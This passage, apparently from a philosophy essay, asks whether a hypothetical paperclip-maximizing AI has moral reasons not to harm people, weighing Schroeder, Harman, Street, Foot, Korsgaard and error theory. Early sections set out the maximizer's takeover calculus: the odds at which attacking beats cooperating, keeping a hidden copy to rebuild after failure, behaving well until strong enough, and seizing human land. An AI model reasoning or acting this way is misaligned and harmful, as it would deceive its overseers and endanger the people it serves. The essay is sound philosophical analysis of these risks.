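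Humans can try to raise the threshold by offering the maximizer more. If they offered terms worth 80 units, it would need more than an 80 per cent chance of success before attacking became the better option. If they offered all the metal in the solar system except the Earth's, and this were 999,999 units out of a million, it would have to be almost certain of winning before it attacked for the last unit. Shulman similarly suggests that people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it would get by successful aggression.

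The threshold would fall from 40 per cent to about 14 if a hidden copy of the maximizer could rebuild the factory after a failed attack and still produce 30 units. If the humans intended to switch the maximizer off however well it behaved, so that cooperation yielded nothing, any chance of success would make attacking worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein therefore think that threats alone are a poor way to restrain an agent that already expects to be shut down.

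Shulman also suggests building systems whose demands we could satisfy with few resources. The maximizer is not such a system, because it always wants more. Even an agent with a modest goal could keep seeking resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and, having made them, could go on acquiring resources to check that it had counted correctly. Still, an agent like this would be much safer to live with. Suppose that it is 99.9 per cent sure of its count, that conquering us would make it 99.99 per cent sure, and that we would melt the paperclips if the attack failed. It would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of victory to make the attack worthwhile.

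Even when its chances pass 40 per cent, the maximizer may again do better by waiting until it is stronger. So a long period of good behaviour wouldn't show that people were safe. If they understood this, they might attack while they still could, and both sides would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

Bostrom grants that circumstances might be arranged so that an agent with a goal like maximizing paperclips would best achieve it by promoting human welfare or acting morally. But he expects such an agent to turn on people when circumstances change, so he warns against relying on instrumental values "as a guarantor of safe conduct" in machines that might become extremely powerful.

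Perhaps no single machine would be strong enough to ignore everyone else. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a contract that would give AI systems legal personhood, including ownership of the computing resources they run on. On this view, a superintelligent system would have reason to keep the contract, partly because it would protect the system from others like it. The maximizer might well value protection from a machine that wanted only staples. But the two machines could leave each other's factories alone and divide the humans' land between them. Humans would be safer if each machine feared that whoever dispossessed the weakest party would then dispossess the next weakest, but the machines might see humans as a special case. Miller and colleagues expect fierce competition to change machines' goals almost entirely, and to favour goals that make a good impression on other machines.

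### Land that is worth more than work

One might still hope that people would always have something to sell, even to a machine that was better than they were at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that one of the maximizer's robots can draw 100 coils of wire or sort 100 crates of scrap in an hour, while Katie can draw one coil or sort ten crates. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up a whole coil for each crate it sorts, while Katie gives up only a tenth of a coil. If she sorts ten crates for the robot, it has time to draw ten more coils. Any wage between one and ten coils an hour therefore leaves both of them better off than if each worked alone. Salib and Goldstein rely on this sort of reasoning when they suggest that humans may remain valuable to AI systems long after the systems have surpassed them.

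The argument shows that trading with Katie is better for the maximizer than having nothing to do with her, but not that it is better than taking what she has. Katie needs food, heating and somewhere to live. Suppose the maximizer could use the same land and energy to make 30 coils an hour. Her work is worth at most nine coils an hour to it, because it has to pay her at least one. If it could evict her without risk, it would lose up to nine coils an hour and gain 30. Katie would still have her comparative advantage, but it wouldn't help her, because the theory assumes that each party keeps what it owns.

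Secure property rights would protect a human scrap sorter better than her skill would. Even if the maximizer bid up the price of land and energy until her wages couldn't buy an hour's food and heating, she could live by renting out some of her land. But then her survival depends on someone enforcing her title to it, and the maximizer will respect that title only while it would lose more by challenging it than it would gain from the land. Bostrom remarks that an agent may want to eliminate threats, and adds in a footnote that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources", so the maximizer might have a use for her body as well as her land.

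### What Katie's need would add

Suppose humans remain strong and watchful, and the maximizer behaves impeccably for a thousand years. It still seems to lack something that decent people have, and the difference can't simply be one of motive. Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. Most of us would say he also has a moral reason to be honest, even though it isn't what moves him. If the desire-based theory is right, the maximizer has no such moral reason, because every reason it has to deal fairly with people depends on paperclips.

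The same fact can serve as both a moral reason and an instrumental one. When Katie runs the wire mill, or has neighbours who care about her, her need can be the maximizer's reason to lift the shelf. But this gives it reason to do only as much for her as the supply of wire requires. If she could operate the mill with a broken foot, the maximizer would have no reason to find her a doctor unless the injury slowed her down or somebody else objected. If it could replace her within the hour, it might have no reason to lift the shelf at all. A moral reason to help Katie is a reason to do what is good for *her*, so training another operator wouldn't satisfy it.

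Moral reasons also differ from the maximizer's reasons to cooperate in how they depend on power. We normally think that Katie's helplessness makes the reason to help her stronger. For the maximizer, her helplessness matters only if someone less helpless takes her side, and the weaker people become in general, the less reason it has to consider them. Schroeder's tests for moral reasons miss this difference because they check whether a reason would survive a change in what the agent wants. A weak maximizer's reason to keep the peace would survive if it came to want staples instead of paperclips, but not if it became invincible.

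The maximizer's reasons to cooperate can be weighty. If an attack has a 5 per cent chance of success, cooperating is worth eight times as much to the maximizer as attacking, and few people keep their promises for reasons as decisive as that. But the number of people who would die doesn't affect this comparison unless their deaths would reduce the supply of wire or provoke the survivors. If the weight of the maximizer's reasons depends on how well its actions promote its goal, an extra million victims who make no difference to paperclips add nothing to its reason not to attack. Schroeder's account of weight was meant to avoid results like this, but it needed every agent to share reasons to favour people, and such reasons were hard to find.

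### Whatever one wants

People often say that everyone has a reason not to kill, whatever they want. Evers distinguishes two principles that might lie behind such a remark:

- *Specific desire independence.* The moral reason has strong modal status, so there is no one desire on which it depends.
- *Wholesale desire independence.* Whether an agent has a moral reason never depends on the content of any of his desires, past, present or future.

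The wholesale principle implies that *what* an agent desires is irrelevant to whether he has moral reasons. It doesn't imply that something without any desires could have reasons, since agency may require desires.

As long as humans are strong, the maximizer's reason to keep the peace comes surprisingly close to satisfying the specific principle. If we replace its desire for paperclips with almost any other, it still has a reason not to provoke people who can switch it off. But the reason fails the wholesale principle, since it exists at any given time only because keeping the peace promotes something the agent then wants. Every other reason that hypotheticalism allows fails the principle in the same way.

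"Whatever they want" could express either principle, and Schroeder can reasonably say that he meant to explain only the specific one. But the way we judge wrongdoers suggests that we mean more than that. Evers quotes Richard Joyce's observation that we don't ask what a criminal wants before we condemn him. If we learned that his crimes served his desires perfectly, and even that he wanted to go to prison, we wouldn't conclude that he ought to have committed them. A defender of the specific principle could reply that we don't ask because any desires he might have would support the same reason. But that is doubtful for the criminal and false for an invincible maximizer.

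Even if every desire supported helping Katie, some critics would still object that Humeans explain moral reasons in the wrong way. When we ask why Katie's need is a reason to help her, we expect an answer about Katie, such as that she is in pain and can't free herself. It seems perverse to answer that freeing her will help keep a wire mill open.

Schroeder replies that the desire stays in the background and isn't part of the reason. This is a good answer to the charge that his theory makes everyone selfish. A nurse on duty has a reason to go to a patient because the patient is in pain. The fact that she took the job helps to explain why the pain is a reason for *her* to go, while a nurse at home can stay there. It doesn't follow that she treats the patient for the sake of her contract, or that she should be thinking about the contract on the way.

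But if the nurse resigned and later met someone in pain, the pain would still be a reason for her to help. Her job explained only why she had a special responsibility for the patient, whereas the desire for paperclips has to explain why Katie's need matters to the maximizer at all. Once people can no longer obstruct or supply the maximizer, it will have no reason to help Katie, even if she is in just as much pain, unless helping her would still lead to more paperclips.

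## What can be said of an agent with no weighty moral reason

Suppose the maximizer has become too strong for anyone to stop and is about to dismantle Katie's city for the steel, with at most a negligible reason not to. We can still call it dangerous, because that depends only on what it can do and is likely to do. Katie and her neighbours also have excellent reasons to resist it, since they want to live. It is much less clear whether dismantling the city would be wrong of the maximizer, or whether the maximizer is bad or irrational. The answers depend on whether we accept that it has no weighty reason to spare the city, and on what we think moral claims imply about reasons.

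### A smaller group

Schroeder could reply that the group that shares moral reasons was never meant to include agents like the maximizer. If it contained all possible agents, one merely possible maximizer would make it false that Katie's need is a reason to help her, even when someone says so to Ronnie as he stands beside the shelf. It would be very strange if a merely possible agent could make an ordinary moral remark false, which is a good argument for a smaller group.

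If the group is all possible human agents, it excludes the diabolical Martian. But McPherson thinks this makes moral reasons only slightly easier to explain, and the paperclip case suggests he is right. A man whose brain injury left him caring only about the number of paperclips would still be a possible human agent. So if a desire for paperclips doesn't support helping Katie, he is a counterexample just as the maximizer was. We could exclude him by requiring members to have normal human concerns. But then it would be unsurprising that every member has moral reasons, because we would have chosen the members for having the desires that explain them.

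McPherson objects for a different reason to limiting the group to agents around here, which he calls an "under-motivated stopping point". If we are willing to make shared reasons relative to a neighbourhood, we might as well be thorough Humeans and make them relative to each agent. Each group would then have one member, so it would be absurd to claim that everyone in the group shares the same reasons. Schroeder might answer that neighbourhoods matter because people who live near one another have to get along. But a maximizer with a factory outside the city is also around here, so to exclude it we would again have to appeal to what it wants.

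*Hypotheticalism and the objectivity of morality* warns that even a roughly universal morality might lack features that people want in a moral system. One such feature is surely that it lets us condemn powerful outsiders. If moral reasons bind only the smaller group, and acting wrongly requires having a moral reason to do otherwise, the maximizer does nothing wrong. It isn't irrational either. We could still call it bad, but only in the sense that a flood is very bad for us.

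### Beings from outer space

Gilbert Harman accepted a similar result in a 1975 paper. He imagined intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and don't care at all about human life or happiness, so the fact that an action would hurt one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman argues in *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish translation of that paper, that it would be odd to say that these beings ought not to hurt us or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would resist them and think of them as terrible enemies to be driven off or even destroyed.

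Harman explains the oddness by distinguishing two kinds of moral judgement. When we make what he calls an *inner judgement*, such as that someone ought to keep a promise, we imply that the person has reasons to keep it, and that we endorse those reasons. We imply no such thing when we call someone evil, a savage or an enemy. Harman writes the moral "ought" as a relation between four things:

Ought(A, D, C, M).

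A is an agent, D a type of action, C the considerations that bear on it, and M a set of motivating attitudes. The formula means roughly that, given C and A's attitudes M, A's best reasons support doing D. Usually the speaker, the audience and the agent all share the attitudes in M, which Harman suggests are intentions to keep to a tacit agreement. But a speaker can also refer to attitudes he doesn't share. A spy might say to the friend who has found him out, "As a citizen you ought to report me, but I hope you won't." In the same way, Katie could tell the maximizer that, as an agent that wants only paperclips, it ought to dismantle the city. She would not be approving of this or making a moral judgement of her own.

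This difference is deeper than those between people with different customs. Harman (1978) points out that Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, although both may be subject to one principle, such as driving on the side that law and custom designate. Katie and the beings from space need not share any such principle.

Harman thinks we can say that what Hitler did was wrong, though it sounds odd, and somehow too weak, to say that it was wrong *of* Hitler to do it. So we can say that dismantling the city would be a wrong act, and that it ought not to happen. Harman also reports Thomas Nagel's observation that we wouldn't say a hurricane ought not to have killed fifty people merely because their deaths were terrible, but we might say it if officials had failed to plan an evacuation. If we say that no machine ought to be taking cities apart, we may similarly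 be blaming whoever built it.

Harman's main evidence is that "it was wrong of Hitler" sounds odd. He thinks it sounds odd because we assume that moral considerations could not have moved Hitler. The scale of the crime does not explain the oddness, he argues, because Stalin's crimes were vast too. If someone believed that Stalin ordered millions of deaths in anguish, to prevent a worse disaster, we could sensibly reply that it was still wrong of him. But the remark about Hitler can be odd and still be true. "It was *not* wrong of Hitler" sounds far worse, which suggests that the original remark is a true understatement. If so, it might also be wrong of the maximizer to dismantle the city.

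### Coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street defends a similar view about agents whose values are bizarre but perfectly consistent. She thinks an agent's reasons depend on what follows from its own values and the ordinary facts. One of her examples is Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula", an emperor who wants other people to suffer and has no value that counts against this. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people. She argues that this seems outrageous partly because we picture an ordinary cruel man, who nearly always cares about something his cruelty damages. An agent whose values all favoured torture would be so unlike anyone we have met that we should be less confident about what he has reason to do.

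Street developed this view in reply to Derek Parfit, who described a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday, and most people find this irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a version of the case in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that when Tuesday comes he regrets having arranged a painful operation for that day. Street points out that his earlier and later selves then work against each other, which might be a reason to call him irrational even if no desire is irrational in itself. This criticism doesn't apply to the maximizer, because its desire for paperclips never changes and it never regrets having made them, so if rationality is only consistency, it is more rational than most of us.

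The drawback of Street's view is that Katie can't truthfully tell the maximizer that it is making a mistake. She can still condemn it, but not quite as she would condemn Caligula, who wants people to suffer and is about as clear a case of evil as there could be. The maximizer is merely indifferent to suffering, so "enemy" seems a better word for it than "evil". We do think badly of Larry for his indifference to his daughter, but perhaps only because we expect fathers to be able to care.

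### Wrong without a reason

Harman has also tried a version of his example on students, which he describes in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*. This time Martians land who are invulnerable to all our weapons, don't care about human beings, and have "no reason whatsoever" not to harm them. Would it be wrong of them to harm us? He describes three replies:

- One student says that it would not be wrong.
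- Another says that it would be wrong and that the Martians have a moral reason not to do it. Reminded that they have no reason at all, this student takes back both claims.
- Another says that it would be wrong, and took "no reason" to mean no reason of self-interest. This student can't see how the Martians could lack a moral reason.

An agent might act wrongly even though it has no reason to act otherwise. Philippa Foot defended this possibility in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), where she compares moral rules with the rules of a club. Suppose the secretary tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room, and then learns that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what anyone thinks of him. The secretary needn't take back what he said, because the rule still applies to the member, although it may give him no reason to obey. Foot thinks the moral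 "should" works in the same way, and that someone who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it can be "convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He needn't be irrational either, since she thinks people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes.

On this view the maximizer acts wrongly and is a villain, but isn't irrational. That seems close to what many people want to say about it.

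Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* also argues that if a rule gave people reasons merely by applying to them regardless of what they wanted, we could create reasons by making up any silly rule. Anyone who insists that moral rules give everyone reasons therefore has to explain why moral rules are different. Foot suspects that the special force of morality is largely a feeling produced by strict teaching. People can feel as if they have to do what morality requires, just as they can feel as if they are falling when they aren't. Krishna (2020), in *Volunteers and Conscripts*, quotes her remark that there is "an element of deception in the official line about morality".

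"Wrong" now seems to matter too little. The maximizer could agree that it is breaking our moral rules and carry on, as a man may agree that his letter breaks the rules of etiquette and send it anyway. Foot even thinks that if we stopped saying outsiders should act differently, we would lose only one of our many ways of expressing hostility to them. She compares this to a case where a shopkeeper is obstructing some people's projects, and they don't say that he *should* move his shop, though they may try to induce him to. Few people would be content to talk about Katie's death in this way. Katie could complain that the maximizer had broken a moral rule, but if she added that it ought to care about moral rules, Foot would say that this was either trivial or made no sense.

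Foot didn't think her view would undermine morality among human beings. Her paper ends with the siege of Leningrad, as Hauptli (2013) reports in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*. The citizens were not troubled by the thought that only their devotion to the city, which they might not have had, kept the Germans out. This is a good answer to the worry about what would happen if people like Ronnie stopped believing that morality binds everyone, because they would still care about one another. But it doesn't reassure anyone about the maximizer, which has no such devotion.

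### What every agent must value

Korsgaard hopes to show that every agent has to value other people, whatever else it wants. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that can reflect on its desires doesn't just act on them. It has to regard them as giving it reasons.
2. Its goals are not worth pursuing independently of anyone's choice. So if it regards them as worth pursuing, it must think that its own choice makes them so.
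3. It must therefore value its own capacity to choose goals.
4. That capacity is no less valuable in other people, so it must value the capacity in them too.

If the argument succeeded, we could say everything we might want to about the maximizer. Dismantling the city would be wrong, and the maximizer would also be irrational, because it would be destroying something it was bound to value.

Harman (1975) assumes without argument that Kantian views of this kind are mistaken. The maximizer might resist them by holding that paperclips matter whether or not it wants them. It would then value its capacity to choose goals only as a tool. Korsgaard would say that it is wrong about where value comes from. But if it corrected this mistake, it might conclude that nothing matters, rather than that people do.

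Getting the maximizer from protecting its own capacity to protecting other people's is harder still, since Katie's mostly doesn't lead to paperclips. Foot rejects the charge that it is inconsistent to want others not to do to you what you propose to do to them, and a similar reply applies to the charge that the maximizer would be inconsistent to protect only its own capacity. Its desire for as many paperclips as possible supports both wanting nobody to melt down its factories and intending to melt down other people's.

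David Enoch raises another difficulty. Suppose Korsgaard is right that nothing counts as an agent unless it values this capacity in everyone. The maximizer could then be a "shmagent", which is just like an agent except that it lacks this commitment, and it might see no reason to become an agent. Korsgaard might deny that a shmagent could act for reasons at all. But then it would be only a very dangerous machine, and we could hardly accuse it of acting wrongly or irrationally.

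### Rejecting the theory

If a theory implies that an agent has no weighty reason to spare a city full of people, perhaps we should reject the theory. Harman's last student would probably reject it. Harman merely stipulated that the Martians had no reason to spare us, but we derived the maximizer's lack of a weighty reason from a desire-based theory and some facts about paperclips. It seems reasonable to be more confident that there is a strong reason not to kill everyone in a city than that all other reasons work like Ronnie's reason to go to a party.

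Foot later gave up the desire-based theory. *Furthering Philippa Foot*, a discussion on an online philosophy forum, quotes her explanation of why her earlier attempts to connect justice with rationality had failed. She had held "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action" and had taken for granted that reasons depend on desires. She came to agree with critics who said she had been objective about right and wrong but subjective about what it is rational to do.

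If reasons don't depend on desires, the suffering of the people in the city can be a weighty reason for the maximizer to spare them, whatever it wants. Dismantling the city would then be wrong, and the maximizer's complete indifference to such a reason would be good grounds for calling it bad. Whether the maximizer would also be irrational depends on what rationality requires. If rationality requires responding to the reasons there are, the maximizer is deeply irrational despite its skill. If it requires only consistency and efficient planning, the maximizer is rational but fails to recognize nearly everything important.

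Opponents of the desire-based theory still have to explain what these reasons are, why they apply to an agent that will never care about them, and why Ronnie's reasons do seem to depend on what he likes. Evers tentatively proposes an account that requires no mysterious entities, on which claims about someone's reasons depend on the *speaker's* values rather than on the agent's desires. This would explain why we don't ask what a criminal wants before we condemn him. On this proposal, we say that Ronnie has a reason to go to the party because we think it is good, other things being equal, for people to get what they want. If we thought that the dancing shouldn't motivate him at all, we probably wouldn't call it a reason for him to go, or we would mean only that he treats it as one.

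On Evers's proposal, Katie can truthfully say that the maximizer has a strong reason to spare the city. She can even deny that it has any reason to make paperclips, unless she thinks there is some value in satisfying a desire like that. But if the maximizer also made claims about reasons, those claims would presumably depend on *its* values, and it could say just as truthfully that it has no reason to spare the city. Katie and the maximizer would then not really be disagreeing, and the maximizer would not have overlooked anything. The proposal lets Katie say that the maximizer has a reason, which Foot would not have allowed in 1972, but it gives her little more than a way of expressing her own values. To say that the maximizer has missed a reason that exists regardless of what anyone values, she would need a more ambitious view that accepts the entities Evers wants to avoid.

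### Error theory

One can also keep the desire-based theory and conclude that our moral claims are false. This is an *error theory* of morality, which Evers attributes to Mackie and Joyce. In outline, the argument is:

1. If it is wrong for an agent to do something, the agent has a reason not to do it that doesn't depend on what the agent wants.
2. All reasons depend on what agents want.
3. So it is never wrong for anyone to do anything.

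Joyce also requires moral reasons to be weighty, which makes the first premise even harder to satisfy. Error theory is attractive partly because it doesn't weaken what people seem to mean when they condemn someone. They seem to mean more than that he has broken a rule like those of a club. Error theorists agree, but they think no act is wrong in that sense.

Error theorists can say that the maximizer is deadly and that its success would be terrible for us, but not that it acts wrongly or is morally bad. On a desire-based theory, it isn't irrational either, because it does what best serves its desire. But error theory doesn't imply that the maximizer has a moral right to the city's steel, since that would be a moral claim too.

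Accepting error theory means giving up much more than a few claims about machines, because the theory applies equally to Ryan, to Liz and to the worst human criminals. A reviewer of Mackie's and Harman's books in The New York Review of Books thinks that even if moral argument went on just as before without objective values, losing the belief in such values would be as profound for many people as losing the belief in God. Evers finds it queer to suppose that moral language is systematically false.

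Harman thinks we can avoid this conclusion even if there is no absolute right and wrong. People who had never heard that motion is relative could still correctly say that a cart was moving, because it was moving relative to the ground. Similarly, people who believe in an absolute morality may say true things about what is wrong relative to the moral framework they have in mind.

This could save much of what we say about one another, but it would not make it wrong of the maximizer to dismantle the city. Harman defines a moral framework that applies to someone as a set of demands the person has strong reasons to follow. Once the maximizer is invincible, it has no strong reason to follow any set of demands that protects Katie, so no such framework applies to it.
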